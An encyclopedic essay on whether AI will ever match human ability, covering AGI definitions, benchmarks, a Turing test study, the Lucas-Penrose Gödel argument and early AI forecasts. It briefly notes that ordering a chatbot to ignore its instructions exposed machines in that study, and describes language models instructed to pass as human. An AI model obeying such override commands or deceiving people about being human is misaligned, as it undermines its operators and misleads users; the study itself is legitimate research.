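# Whether AI will ever fully match human ability, or computers will remain assistants

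## What counts as matching human ability, and what "never" could mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that people use their minds for, such as holding a conversation or planning a building. Human-level AI would do what people can do at least as well as they do it. People have argued since the first electronic computers about whether anyone can build it. Some expect machines to eventually match people. Others think computers will remain assistants however much computing power grows, with a person always setting the goal, directing the work and judging the result.

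Whether AI will ever fully match human ability depends on which abilities count, and whose. Experts disagreed about this in September 2026, just after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the era of artificial general intelligence had begun. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to perform across the whole range of human cognitive tasks, though nearly every author draws the line in a different place. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh was sure that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought that nobody had a definition stable enough to judge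 by. OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term". Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google for Scientific American's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived years ago with the first language models, because they were general even though they were barely articulate.

These people largely agree about what the systems do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against competing families of definitions. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those that require a full human profile of mental abilities or speed in learning new skills, and it was undecided under an economic definition because there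 wasn't enough data on jobs replaced. The author did all the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may already be out of date, but the definitions will still conflict.

### What computers compute

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that someone can follow without using judgment, like the method for long multiplication. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that reduces instruction-following to a few simple operations. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. The table determines what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the symbol under the head and the machine's current state. Turing showed that a single machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape contains a description of that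 machine. An ordinary computer is such a universal machine, except that its memory is finite.

The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine could work out anything a person could by following an algorithm with unlimited paper and time. Nobody can prove it outright, because "following an algorithm" is an informal idea. Its main support is that very different attempts to make the idea precise all give the same set of computable functions.

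Greater computing power, meaning more arithmetic operations per second or in total for one training run, makes more computations feasible within a given time or budget, but under the Church-Turing thesis it does not change what is computable at all. The thesis does not by itself imply that a computer can do whatever a mind can do, because it covers only rule-following. That conclusion requires a further premise, usually that the brain is a physical system and that a computer could therefore simulate it.

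Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula arranged in layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and passes on a signal. Training sets those numbers. The developers' software runs an example through the network, measures the error, adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and repeats this a huge number of times. The finished network still runs as an algorithm on an ordinary computer, although no programmer wrote the steps it uses to tell a cat from a dog. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Although this is a single task, doing it well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, which is why Agüera y Arcas calls such models general.

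*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as software, built around one or more models, that takes actions in some environment, such as opening a web page or running code. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, to compare these agents with each other and with people.

### Four bars

The lowest of the usual standards is passing as human in conversation, which Turing proposed in 1950. Machines have now met a version of it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges held five-minute text conversations with a real person and with the model GPT-4.5, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time.

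Doing most paid desk work is a harder standard to meet. It is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter, outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", though that phrase, read literally, also covers plumbing. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark for this standard: 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work. An agent attempts each project from start to finish, and judges compare the result with what a client would expect from a commissioned professional. When the benchmark came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 did so on 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about whether AI could do ordinary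 jobs, because self-contained commissions leave out the colleagues, interruptions and half-stated requests that most jobs involve.

A broader standard than desk work is every cognitive task, but "as well as people" is harder to define here. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. That objection is sound when the comparison group is left unspecified, and the natural reply is to specify one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), written at Google DeepMind, does this with a framework that divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). A system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the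 same unpublished tests, and the system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperformed. "Matching human ability" could then mean outperforming half the sample on every faculty or, much more demandingly, outperforming 99% of it on every faculty.

Other definitions compare machines with different groups of people. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", requires a "Competent AGI" to reach the median of adults who already have the skill in question, on most cognitive tasks. Google (2025) also asks for only "most" cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and gives equal weight to ten areas of ability, adapted from the tests psychologists use on people. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent, with full marks in mathematics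 and zero for storing new long-term memories. The most demanding definition in circulation requires a machine to equal the best human professionals at virtually everything cognitive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists it in a survey of definitions for the research organization RAND.

The highest standard also includes physical work. The psychologist Gary Marcus has proposed testing whether an AI can cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen. Morris and colleagues deliberately exclude such tasks from their definition of AGI, noting that robots lag behind software. So someone who says AI has matched people and someone who says it hasn't because it can't make a bed may both be correct by their own standards.

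An architect's job shows how a system can clear one bar and miss the next. A system might pass in conversation, answering a client's messages so naturally that the client takes it for a junior partner, but fail at desk work, producing a full set of drawings for a house extension that no builder could use. A better system might produce drawings the client would gladly pay for. But over a two-year project, an architect also remembers why the staircase moved in March, notices when a cost estimate is shaky, and works out that the couple commissioning the house want different houses. A system that starts each week with no memory of the last falls short of the cognitive bar, even if its drawings sell well. A system that does all of this still lacks the physical ability to climb into the roof and feel a damp beam.

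The order is only a convenience, since a machine could meet one standard and fail another. It could do an architect's desk work but be recognized as a machine at once in conversation because it knows too much. Some of the most accurate judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment decided whether a witness was human by what the witness did not know. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude the kind of specialized know-how employers pay for, so a system could score 100 percent on their tests and still be no use in an architect's office.

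The best human performance is also not the highest possible. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, points out that a machine held strictly to human level would be unable to multiply 317 by 913 unaided, because most people can't do it in their heads. If "general" means able to learn anything that any agent can learn, people are not general, and matching them is a more modest goal than building a general intelligence.

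### Ability without a mind

None of these standards requires a machine to be conscious. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" to mean the thesis that a suitably programmed computer is a mind and literally understands. Morris and colleagues set that thesis aside when defining AGI, because scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious but can check whether it completed a task. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) similarly distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works through processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which performs as well as ours by any means.

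Whether computers will remain assistants is a question about capability. A machine might do an architect's whole job without feeling anything, and consciousness would not guarantee that it did the job well. Understanding matters here only if a machine without it would fail at some task. Some critics of AI argue that it would. That is a claim about capability, so tests can provide evidence for or against it.

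### The assistant role

Being an assistant is a role, not a level of ability. A person sets the goal, directs the work and judges the result, while the machine does part of the work, possibly most of it. The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues is an example. Language models wrote most of its prose, while the human researchers supplied the outlines, checked the facts and corrected the models' errors, including citations of papers that did not exist.

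The reverse is just as possible. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy, the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, as a choice that developers make separately from capability. They sort agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. If the same agent is asked for a report on the economic effects of AI, a user who is the operator plans the research and gets search suggestions, while a user who is a consultant comments on a plan that the agent draws up and carries out. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every step, while one that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day unwatched. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly advises organizations to let an assessment of what an agent can do inform, but not settle, what they allow it to do alone.

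*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades research systems from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene. At level 4, a system poses its own subsidiary questions and runs its own experiments within a broad domain that people have chosen, and at level 5 it also picks the important problems. The word "assistant" stops fitting somewhere between these two levels, because people no longer set the goal.

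Whether AI matches human ability therefore doesn't settle whether computers remain assistants. Machines might surpass people and still follow instructions, or they might stop being assistants while still below human level, if someone finds it cheaper to put a mediocre system in charge.

### Four routes to permanent assistance

Computers would remain assistants forever if logic, mathematics or physics made human-level AI impossible, whatever the resources. Computation does have limits of this kind. For example, Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. An argument that human-level AI is impossible must show that people can do something that such a limit prevents computers from doing. The argument therefore rests on a proof and the truth of its premises, and neither AI's current failures nor faster chips in the future would affect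 it.

Human-level AI might instead be possible in principle but never achieved in practice, because developers never have enough data, knowledge, money or time. The relevant evidence is how fast ability grows as developers add computing power and data, and whether that growth flattens. The scores on freelance projects are evidence against a ceiling at the 2025 level, but they cannot show where growth will end.

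A third possibility is that engineers could build such machines, but they wouldn't be worth the cost because people do the job for less. The relevant evidence is wages, energy prices and the cost of running models. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between whether a capability exists and whether it is deployed. In the expert survey they cite, the median date is 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

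Finally, people might decide not to build such machines, or to build them but tightly restrict what they can do. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) states the first position in its title. Morris and colleagues expect that some capable systems will go unused for legal, ethical or social reasons. This route depends on whether laws and agreements hold when people could gain by breaking them. Benchmark scores affect that only indirectly, since higher scores make breaking the rules more tempting. This is also the only route that someone can abandon at any time, so "never" would have to mean that people renew the decision indefinitely.

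### What it takes to refute a "never"

The claim that no machine will ever match human ability covers every machine that anyone will ever build, so one success would refute it. No number of failures can confirm it, because the next machine may differ from all the earlier ones. Failures can still lower a reasonable person's expectations, especially if many different designs fail at the same point for the same reason, but only a proof of impossibility could establish the claim. The opposite claim, that some machine someday will, could be established by one success but not refuted by any failure. Only claims with a date attached, such as "not before 2040", are certain to be tested.

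At the higher bars there is a complication. To say that a machine has matched people at every cognitive task is to make a universal claim as well, this time about tasks:

- Success means that there is a machine M such that, for every task T, M does T at least as well as people.
- "Never" means that for every machine M there is some task T at which M falls short.

One good experiment can settle whether a computer passes a conversation test of fixed length, because the test is a single task. The list of tasks covered by "every cognitive task" is endless, so OpenAI's models could pass benchmarks for years without showing that they can do them all. To dispute that claim about Astra, Walsh needs only one thing that a child can do and Astra cannot. After Astra scored highly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation reported "meaningful progress towards generalisation" but declined to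 call the model AGI.

A finite set of tests like the one Burnell and colleagues propose could settle the claim, but only if both sides accept the tests beforehand and don't change them afterwards, which they have seldom done. As Musser recounts, the field used to respond to each advance in AI, from chess to chatbots, by moving the boundary between human and machine ability to keep the two separate. The leading companies now have reasons to move it the other way.

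## Early objections to thinking machines and the argument from Gödel's theorem, 1843 to 1996

Ada Lovelace described the computer as an assistant before anyone had built one. In 1843 she published an English translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed to run on punched cards but never finished, and added long notes of her own. In *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and that its job was to help them use what they already knew.

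Lovelace was warning her readers against exaggerated hopes, but she thought the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could operate on. She also expected it to remove human error from long calculations. Her example was the motion of the moon, where astronomers' results agreed exactly on only 101 of about 295 coefficients.

Lovelace knew that the engine could work out results nobody had seen before, but she thought a person would always have to give it the series of operations, because it could not find them itself. Her remark can also be read as the weaker claim that a program and its input determine what a computer does. That claim is true of every computer, including those that run language models.

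One of Turing's two replies to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) was that machines often took him by surprise. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact knows all its consequences. He had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict from its answers how it would respond to a new number. This is a weak reply to Lovelace because, although it shows that people can't foresee everything a program will do, Turing had still supplied the method himself.

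Turing also replied that machines could learn. He estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that imitated an adult mind, so he suggested writing a much simpler one, comparable to a child's mind, and educating it. The teacher would use rewards and punishments along with ordinary instruction, while the experimenter would try changes to the program and keep the ones that helped. Such a teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Developers now train neural networks in a broadly similar way, without writing the steps that the finished network follows. That answers Lovelace's objection as she put it. A critic can still suspect that a trained network only rearranges what people have already written, but tests of what networks produce can bear on that suspicion.

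Turing also suggested why people were so sure that machines would never be kind, have a sense of humor or do anything really new. They had seen thousands of machines, nearly all ugly and useless for any purpose but their own, and had concluded that machines must be like that. He compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

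### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit in a separate room and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In the version researchers now treat as standard, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

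Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also believed that by the end of the century, educated people would talk of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

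No machine had passed the Turing test by 2000. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, an essay published in The New Atlantis when programs still could not pass, concluded that no computer had come close to real thinking. A 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen has made the essay's claim about passing out of date. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side on a split screen. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analyzed 1,023 games.

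They tested three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple hand-written rules. ELIZA served as a check, because interrogators who could not recognize it as a machine would probably be guessing. Some models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others also received a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human.

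| System | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do no better than the 50 percent expected by chance. GPT-4.5 and Llama-3.1-405B both passed with the persona, and GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the real people it competed against. Turing's own figure was much less demanding, requiring a machine to fool the interrogator only three times in ten. Both models met it without any persona, and ELIZA nearly did among the Prolific workers. Turing's prediction was about a quarter of a century early, and he badly underestimated the storage needed. Llama has 405 billion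 adjustable numbers, which even at one binary digit each would take about four hundred times the space he allowed.

The persona makes the result look like a trick, and style did matter, since interrogators cited the way a witness wrote more often than anything else. Jones and Bergen reply that although superficial slips could make a machine fail, it could not win on style alone, because in every game it had to seem more human than an actual person. That is a fair reply about humanlikeness, but most interrogators made small talk, and only 12 percent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. The most effective approaches were to say something bizarre or to order the witness to ignore its instructions, and few people tried them. The interrogators were also laypeople with no reward for getting it right. Experts with an hour and money at stake might do much better.

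The New Atlantis essay makes a more basic objection: Turing asserted that a machine that passes is thinking, but never argued for it. The essay points out that we accept any human being as a thinker on sight, without examining their answers. Jones and Bergen also largely give up the claim about thinking, and describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness. Their experiment shows that a language model can pass for a human stranger in a short text conversation, but it gives little evidence about whether the model could do the stranger's job.

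### A true sentence that a system cannot prove

One of the objections that Turing considered in 1950 differs from the others because it starts from a theorem about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms, together with rules for deriving theorems from them mechanically. It is consistent if nobody can derive both a sentence and its negation from it. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem, which states that for any consistent formal system F that includes the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, there is a true sentence about whole numbers that F cannot prove.

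Gödel built the sentence in three steps:

1. He gave every formula a code number, and every list of formulas too. A proof is just a list of formulas that obeys the rules, and checking one is a mechanical job. So "list number p is a proof of formula number n" becomes a statement about the numbers p and n, much like "p is divisible by n", and F can express it.
2. Some formulas have a blank in them, such as "x is even". If that formula happens to have the number 52, then filling the blank with the formula's own number gives "52 is even".
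3. Now take the formula "F has no proof of the sentence that results from filling the blank in formula number x with x". This formula also has a number, u. Filling its blank with u gives a sentence, G(F), which is true exactly when F has no proof of the sentence that results from filling the blank in formula number u with u. That sentence is G(F) itself.

So G(F) is true exactly when F cannot prove it. Suppose F did prove it. A calculation in F could verify the proof, so F would also prove that G(F) is provable. This contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is true.

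The reasoning in the last paragraph is elementary enough to carry out inside F, as long as F includes the usual principles of arithmetic. F can therefore prove the sentence "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which no consistent F can do. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

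### Lucas's argument

Turing knew that his own results on computation implied a similar limit. For any given question-answering machine, he could construct a yes-or-no question about machines that it would either get wrong or never answer. He replied to those who drew conclusions about the mind from this that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. He added that people often get things wrong too, and that finding a question one machine fails on is a "petty triumph", since another machine might answer it.

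The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that this reply missed the point. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has only a finite number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions.
2. We can write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules. The truths of arithmetic that the machine can produce are then the theorems of a formal system F.
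3. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G(F) as a truth.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
5. That person can therefore do something that the machine cannot. The same goes for any other machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

An obvious response is to add G(F) to the machine's axioms. Lucas answered that this makes a different machine, with a Gödel sentence of its own. Programming the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences indefinitely doesn't help either, because the rule for adding them is part of a larger formal system that also has a Gödel sentence. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that provisionally accepts unproved conjectures and drops any that lead to contradictions. Lucas replied that the machine must choose its conjectures either at random, in which case it would not look intelligent,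 or by rules, to which Gödel's method applies.

On the petty triumph, Lucas said he was trying to show that minds are different from machines, not better, and that one difference is enough. He compared the dispute to a game in which the believer in mechanical minds has to name a particular machine and stick to it, and Lucas then finds something it can't do.

Even if the argument works, it implies very little about what computers will be useful for. Lucas accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and that engineers could build one to simulate any particular piece of mindlike behavior, though no single machine could simulate all of it. He called the question the machine could not answer "niggling". A computer that could not produce its own Gödel sentence, a task no client has ever paid for, could still draw up the plans for a house extension and run the architect's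 office. It would fail only a standard that covers every cognitive task, and only because of this one kind of task.

Lucas also conceded that a sufficiently complicated artifact, built of "valves and relays", might start to do things on its own account and get Gödel's question right. He would then say that it had a mind and no longer call it a machine. This concedes less to artificial intelligence than it seems to, because a program on an ordinary computer carries out an algorithm however complicated it becomes, so by Lucas's own reasoning it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce.

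### Whether we can know that we are consistent

The weak point is step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows a person only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. A machine that works by the rules of F can derive the same conditional. The person can know more than the machine only by also knowing that F is consistent, and Lucas has to explain how anyone could know that about a system that supposedly reproduces all of their own mathematical reasoning.

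Rogers had raised this difficulty before Lucas published, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Standard logic allows anyone to derive any sentence from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could produce its Gödel sentence, and step 3 would not apply to it. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes and not a settled policy. He argued that people drop a contradiction when they notice it, while an inconsistent machine would go on to assert anything.

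That answer deals with a machine that openly contradicts itself, but not with a contradiction so well hidden that nobody has run into it. Lucas himself pointed out that the intuitive theory of sets, which seemed plain common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. As a last resort, he argued that we have to assume our own consistency if we are to think at all. Perhaps we do, but an unavoidable assumption may still be false, and a machine could make the same one.

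The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a person might not even be able to find the sentence G(F). Constructing it requires understanding F in detail, and the system that describes a human mind could be too complicated for any human to understand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They could help write out a very long sentence, but it is harder to see how they could assure him that F was consistent.

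In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. H. Whiteley called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and illustrated it with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, while everyone else can see that it is true. Nobody would conclude that everyone else has a mental power Lucas lacks. He can't consistently assert the sentence because it is about him, and a machine may be unable to assert G(F) for the same reason. The parallel is not exact, because Whiteley's sentence is in ordinary language and G(F) is a statement of arithmetic, but it does show that being unable to assert something others can see is true need not be a sign of lesser intelligence.

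D. Boyer replied to Lucas in 1983 that a person produces only a finite amount of work in a lifetime, and that a machine could reproduce any finite body of work. Lucas objected that the question is what a person could do, not what they happen to have done by the time they die. His argument concerns an idealized mind with unlimited time and paper, whereas the usual standards for human-level AI compare machines with actual people.

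Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no human mind could ever solve them. Lucas believed that Gödel thought the second alternative false, which would put Gödel on his side. But that would have been a further conviction about the reach of human reason, since the theorem leaves both alternatives open. If some problems are beyond everyone, people and machines may have limits of the same kind.

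### Penrose's two arguments

The Oxford mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), in a form close to Lucas's but based on Turing's theorem about computation. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he tried to repair it. He argued that no system we could know to be sound captures human mathematical reasoning, where a system is sound if everything it proves is true. The philosopher David Chalmers accepted this in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), but saw no threat to AI in the idea that we are a sound formal system and can't tell which one. If our reasoning is such a system, Gödel's theorem leads us to expect that we can't establish its soundness by that reasoning alone.

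Penrose therefore had to show that we could recognize the system as sound if someone showed it to us. He argued that we would see that each axiom was true and each rule valid, since mathematicians don't rely on rules they find dubious. Chalmers replied that the system might be a simulation of a whole brain, or a neural network, with nothing in it that looks like an axiom. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules that yield the same theorems, but a single "rule" might then be as complicated as the whole program. Someone checking a modern language model this way would face billions of numbers, none of which is true or false by itself.

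Chalmers also considered whether brain science could tell us which system we are, and answered that a machine could learn this in the same way. If a person can learn from outside evidence that F is consistent, so can a machine that runs F and has access to that evidence, because Gödel's theorem limits only what F can prove unaided.

Chalmers took another argument in the book more seriously, and complained that most commentators had missed it. It does not require anyone to inspect F. In simplified form, a mathematician reasons as follows:

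1. Suppose that F captures all of my mathematical reasoning, or "I am F" for short.
2. My reasoning is sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" added. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound too.
3. Therefore the Gödel sentence of F′, G(F′), is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition that I am F, and that is exactly the sort of reasoning that F′ contains.
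6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F may be.

Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this argument, but eventually traced the problem to the claim in step 2 that the mathematician knows their own reasoning is sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, he showed that this claim leads to a contradiction even without assuming anything about formal systems. For any reasoner who is certain of being consistent, Gödel's method yields a sentence H that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe H. The reasoner can then argue: "If I believed H, I would know that I believed it. I would also believe what follows from H, which is that I don't believe it. That would make me inconsistent. I am consistent, so I don't believe H, and therefore H is true." The reasoner now believes H and is therefore inconsistent.

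The same contradiction arises whether or not the reasoner is a computer. Penrose had blamed it on assuming that he was a formal system, but claiming to know his own soundness was enough to cause it. Chalmers concluded that we may well be sound, but that we cannot know it with the certainty Penrose's argument requires.

Penrose (1996) answered his critics. The logician Solomon Feferman had found technical errors in the book and had noticed that Penrose used "sound" in more than one sense. Penrose accepted the corrections, denied that they affected his main argument, and used the distinction between senses to answer Chalmers. He claimed certainty only about P-sentences, which state that a specified computation never stops. Chalmers's sentence H is about what a reasoner believes, so it is not a P-sentence and the paradox does not arise. Penrose imagined a reasoner that judges only P-sentences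 and is always right about them. Such a reasoner can believe in its own soundness without contradiction. He also maintained that the argument needs only the supposition "I am F", not Chalmers's stronger supposition "I know that I am F".

This shows that trust in one's own reasoning need not be contradictory if its scope is narrow enough, but the main argument may not survive the narrowing. Step 5 depends on the conclusion "if I am F, then G(F′) is true", and F′ has to contain the reasoning that leads to it. That conclusion is partly about the mathematician, so it isn't a P-sentence. If F covers only P-sentences, there is no guarantee that F′ contains the reasoning. If F also covers statements about the mathematician's own beliefs, Chalmers's paradox may return. Penrose acknowledged that readers might worry about how a formal system could use the statement "I am F", and referred them to a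 longer construction in the book. He also wrote that his real reason for rejecting the computational view of the mind was the bare Gödel argument, not this one. That brings the dispute back to whether we can know that we are consistent.

Mathematicians' own record suggests that such certainty is hard to reach. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used this case against Penrose. Penrose distinguished such errors, which mathematicians can correct by their own standards, from conclusions that are "unassailably" true. McDermott thought the word too vague to support this distinction. A mathematician whose unassailable conclusions are all true is an ideal, and a machine could match every living mathematician without matching that ideal.

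Penrose also argued that if human understanding is not computable, some physical process in the brain must do what no computer can simulate. He looked for it in quantum effects inside microtubules, the tiny protein tubes found in cells. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, summarized the two books as claiming that nobody can construct an artificial mind without new physics. The main objection is that the brain is a poor place for delicate quantum effects. S. A. Klein argued that it is too warm and its proteins too floppy, and noted that Penrose himself accepted that nerve cells fire in the ordinary classical way. There is also little reason to look for non-computable physics without the Gödel argument. Even if Penrose were right, engineers might one day use the same physics to build a device that could do a mathematician's job, though it would not be a computer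 in Turing's sense.

### What machine proofs change

Computation has been able to do research mathematics beyond reasonable doubt since November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude, with guidance from the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture about prime numbers is equivalent to one of Penrose's P-sentences. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anyone who took the Gödel argument to mean that great theorems require an insight no computer can have was mistaken.

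For each machine, Lucas's argument concerns one sentence that the machine cannot prove, so it never implied that machines would fail to prove great theorems. Machine proofs therefore don't change the argument's logic, and the case against it is still that nobody has shown how a person could know the consistency of the system that describes their own reasoning. The proofs do weaken the motive for believing in a non-computable faculty, since mathematicians no longer need one to explain how anybody settles hard questions about numbers. Even a proof checked in Lean can be trusted only if Lean's axioms are consistent, and if they are, neither a machine nor a mathematician can prove it from those axioms alone.

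## Hand-written rules, common sense and tacit knowledge, 1957 to the 1990s

While philosophers argued about Gödel's theorem, the first AI researchers were trying to describe intelligence in enough detail to program it. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College on what McCarthy had named artificial intelligence. They would start from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". If they were right, researchers still had to find those descriptions and turn them into programs.

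Herbert Simon and Allen Newell soon had a program, the Logic Theorist, that could prove theorems in elementary logic. It relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to a solution but do not guarantee one. In a 1957 lecture he wrote with Newell, Simon announced that "intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of humans" and made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the lecture at length. The table lists the four predictions and two later forecasts, one by Simon and one by Minsky.

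| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem (same) | 1967 | Not by then, though AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| A computer will write music that critics value (same) | 1967 | Doubtful: a computer in Illinois was already composing in 1957, but to no general acclaim |
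| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs (same) | 1967 | This has not happened |
| Machines will be capable of any work a man can do (Simon, 1960) | 1980 | Wrong |
| The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation (Minsky, 1967) | About 1997 | Wrong |

The chess forecast came true thirty years late, and the victory meant less than AI's pioneers had expected. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recounts that many pioneers thought working out how to play great chess would reveal how people think. Deep Blue won largely by examining enormous numbers of positions, and it could only play chess.

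Some of these forecasts sound more extreme out of context. In 1960 Simon added that people would keep their greatest advantage in handling rough, irregular surroundings and in face-to-face work. The most extravagant forecast of the period, a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years", was attributed to Minsky by a journalist in a 1970 Life magazine article, but Minsky denied having said it.

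### Dreyfus and the horse with hay fever

RAND, where Newell and Simon did some of their work, recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess that work, according to Brey (2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described a field that repeatedly had early successes and then stalled. A ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's chess program in 35 moves. An eminent scientist had claimed that a program found a proof about isosceles triangles that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Pappus had given the same proof in about 300 AD.

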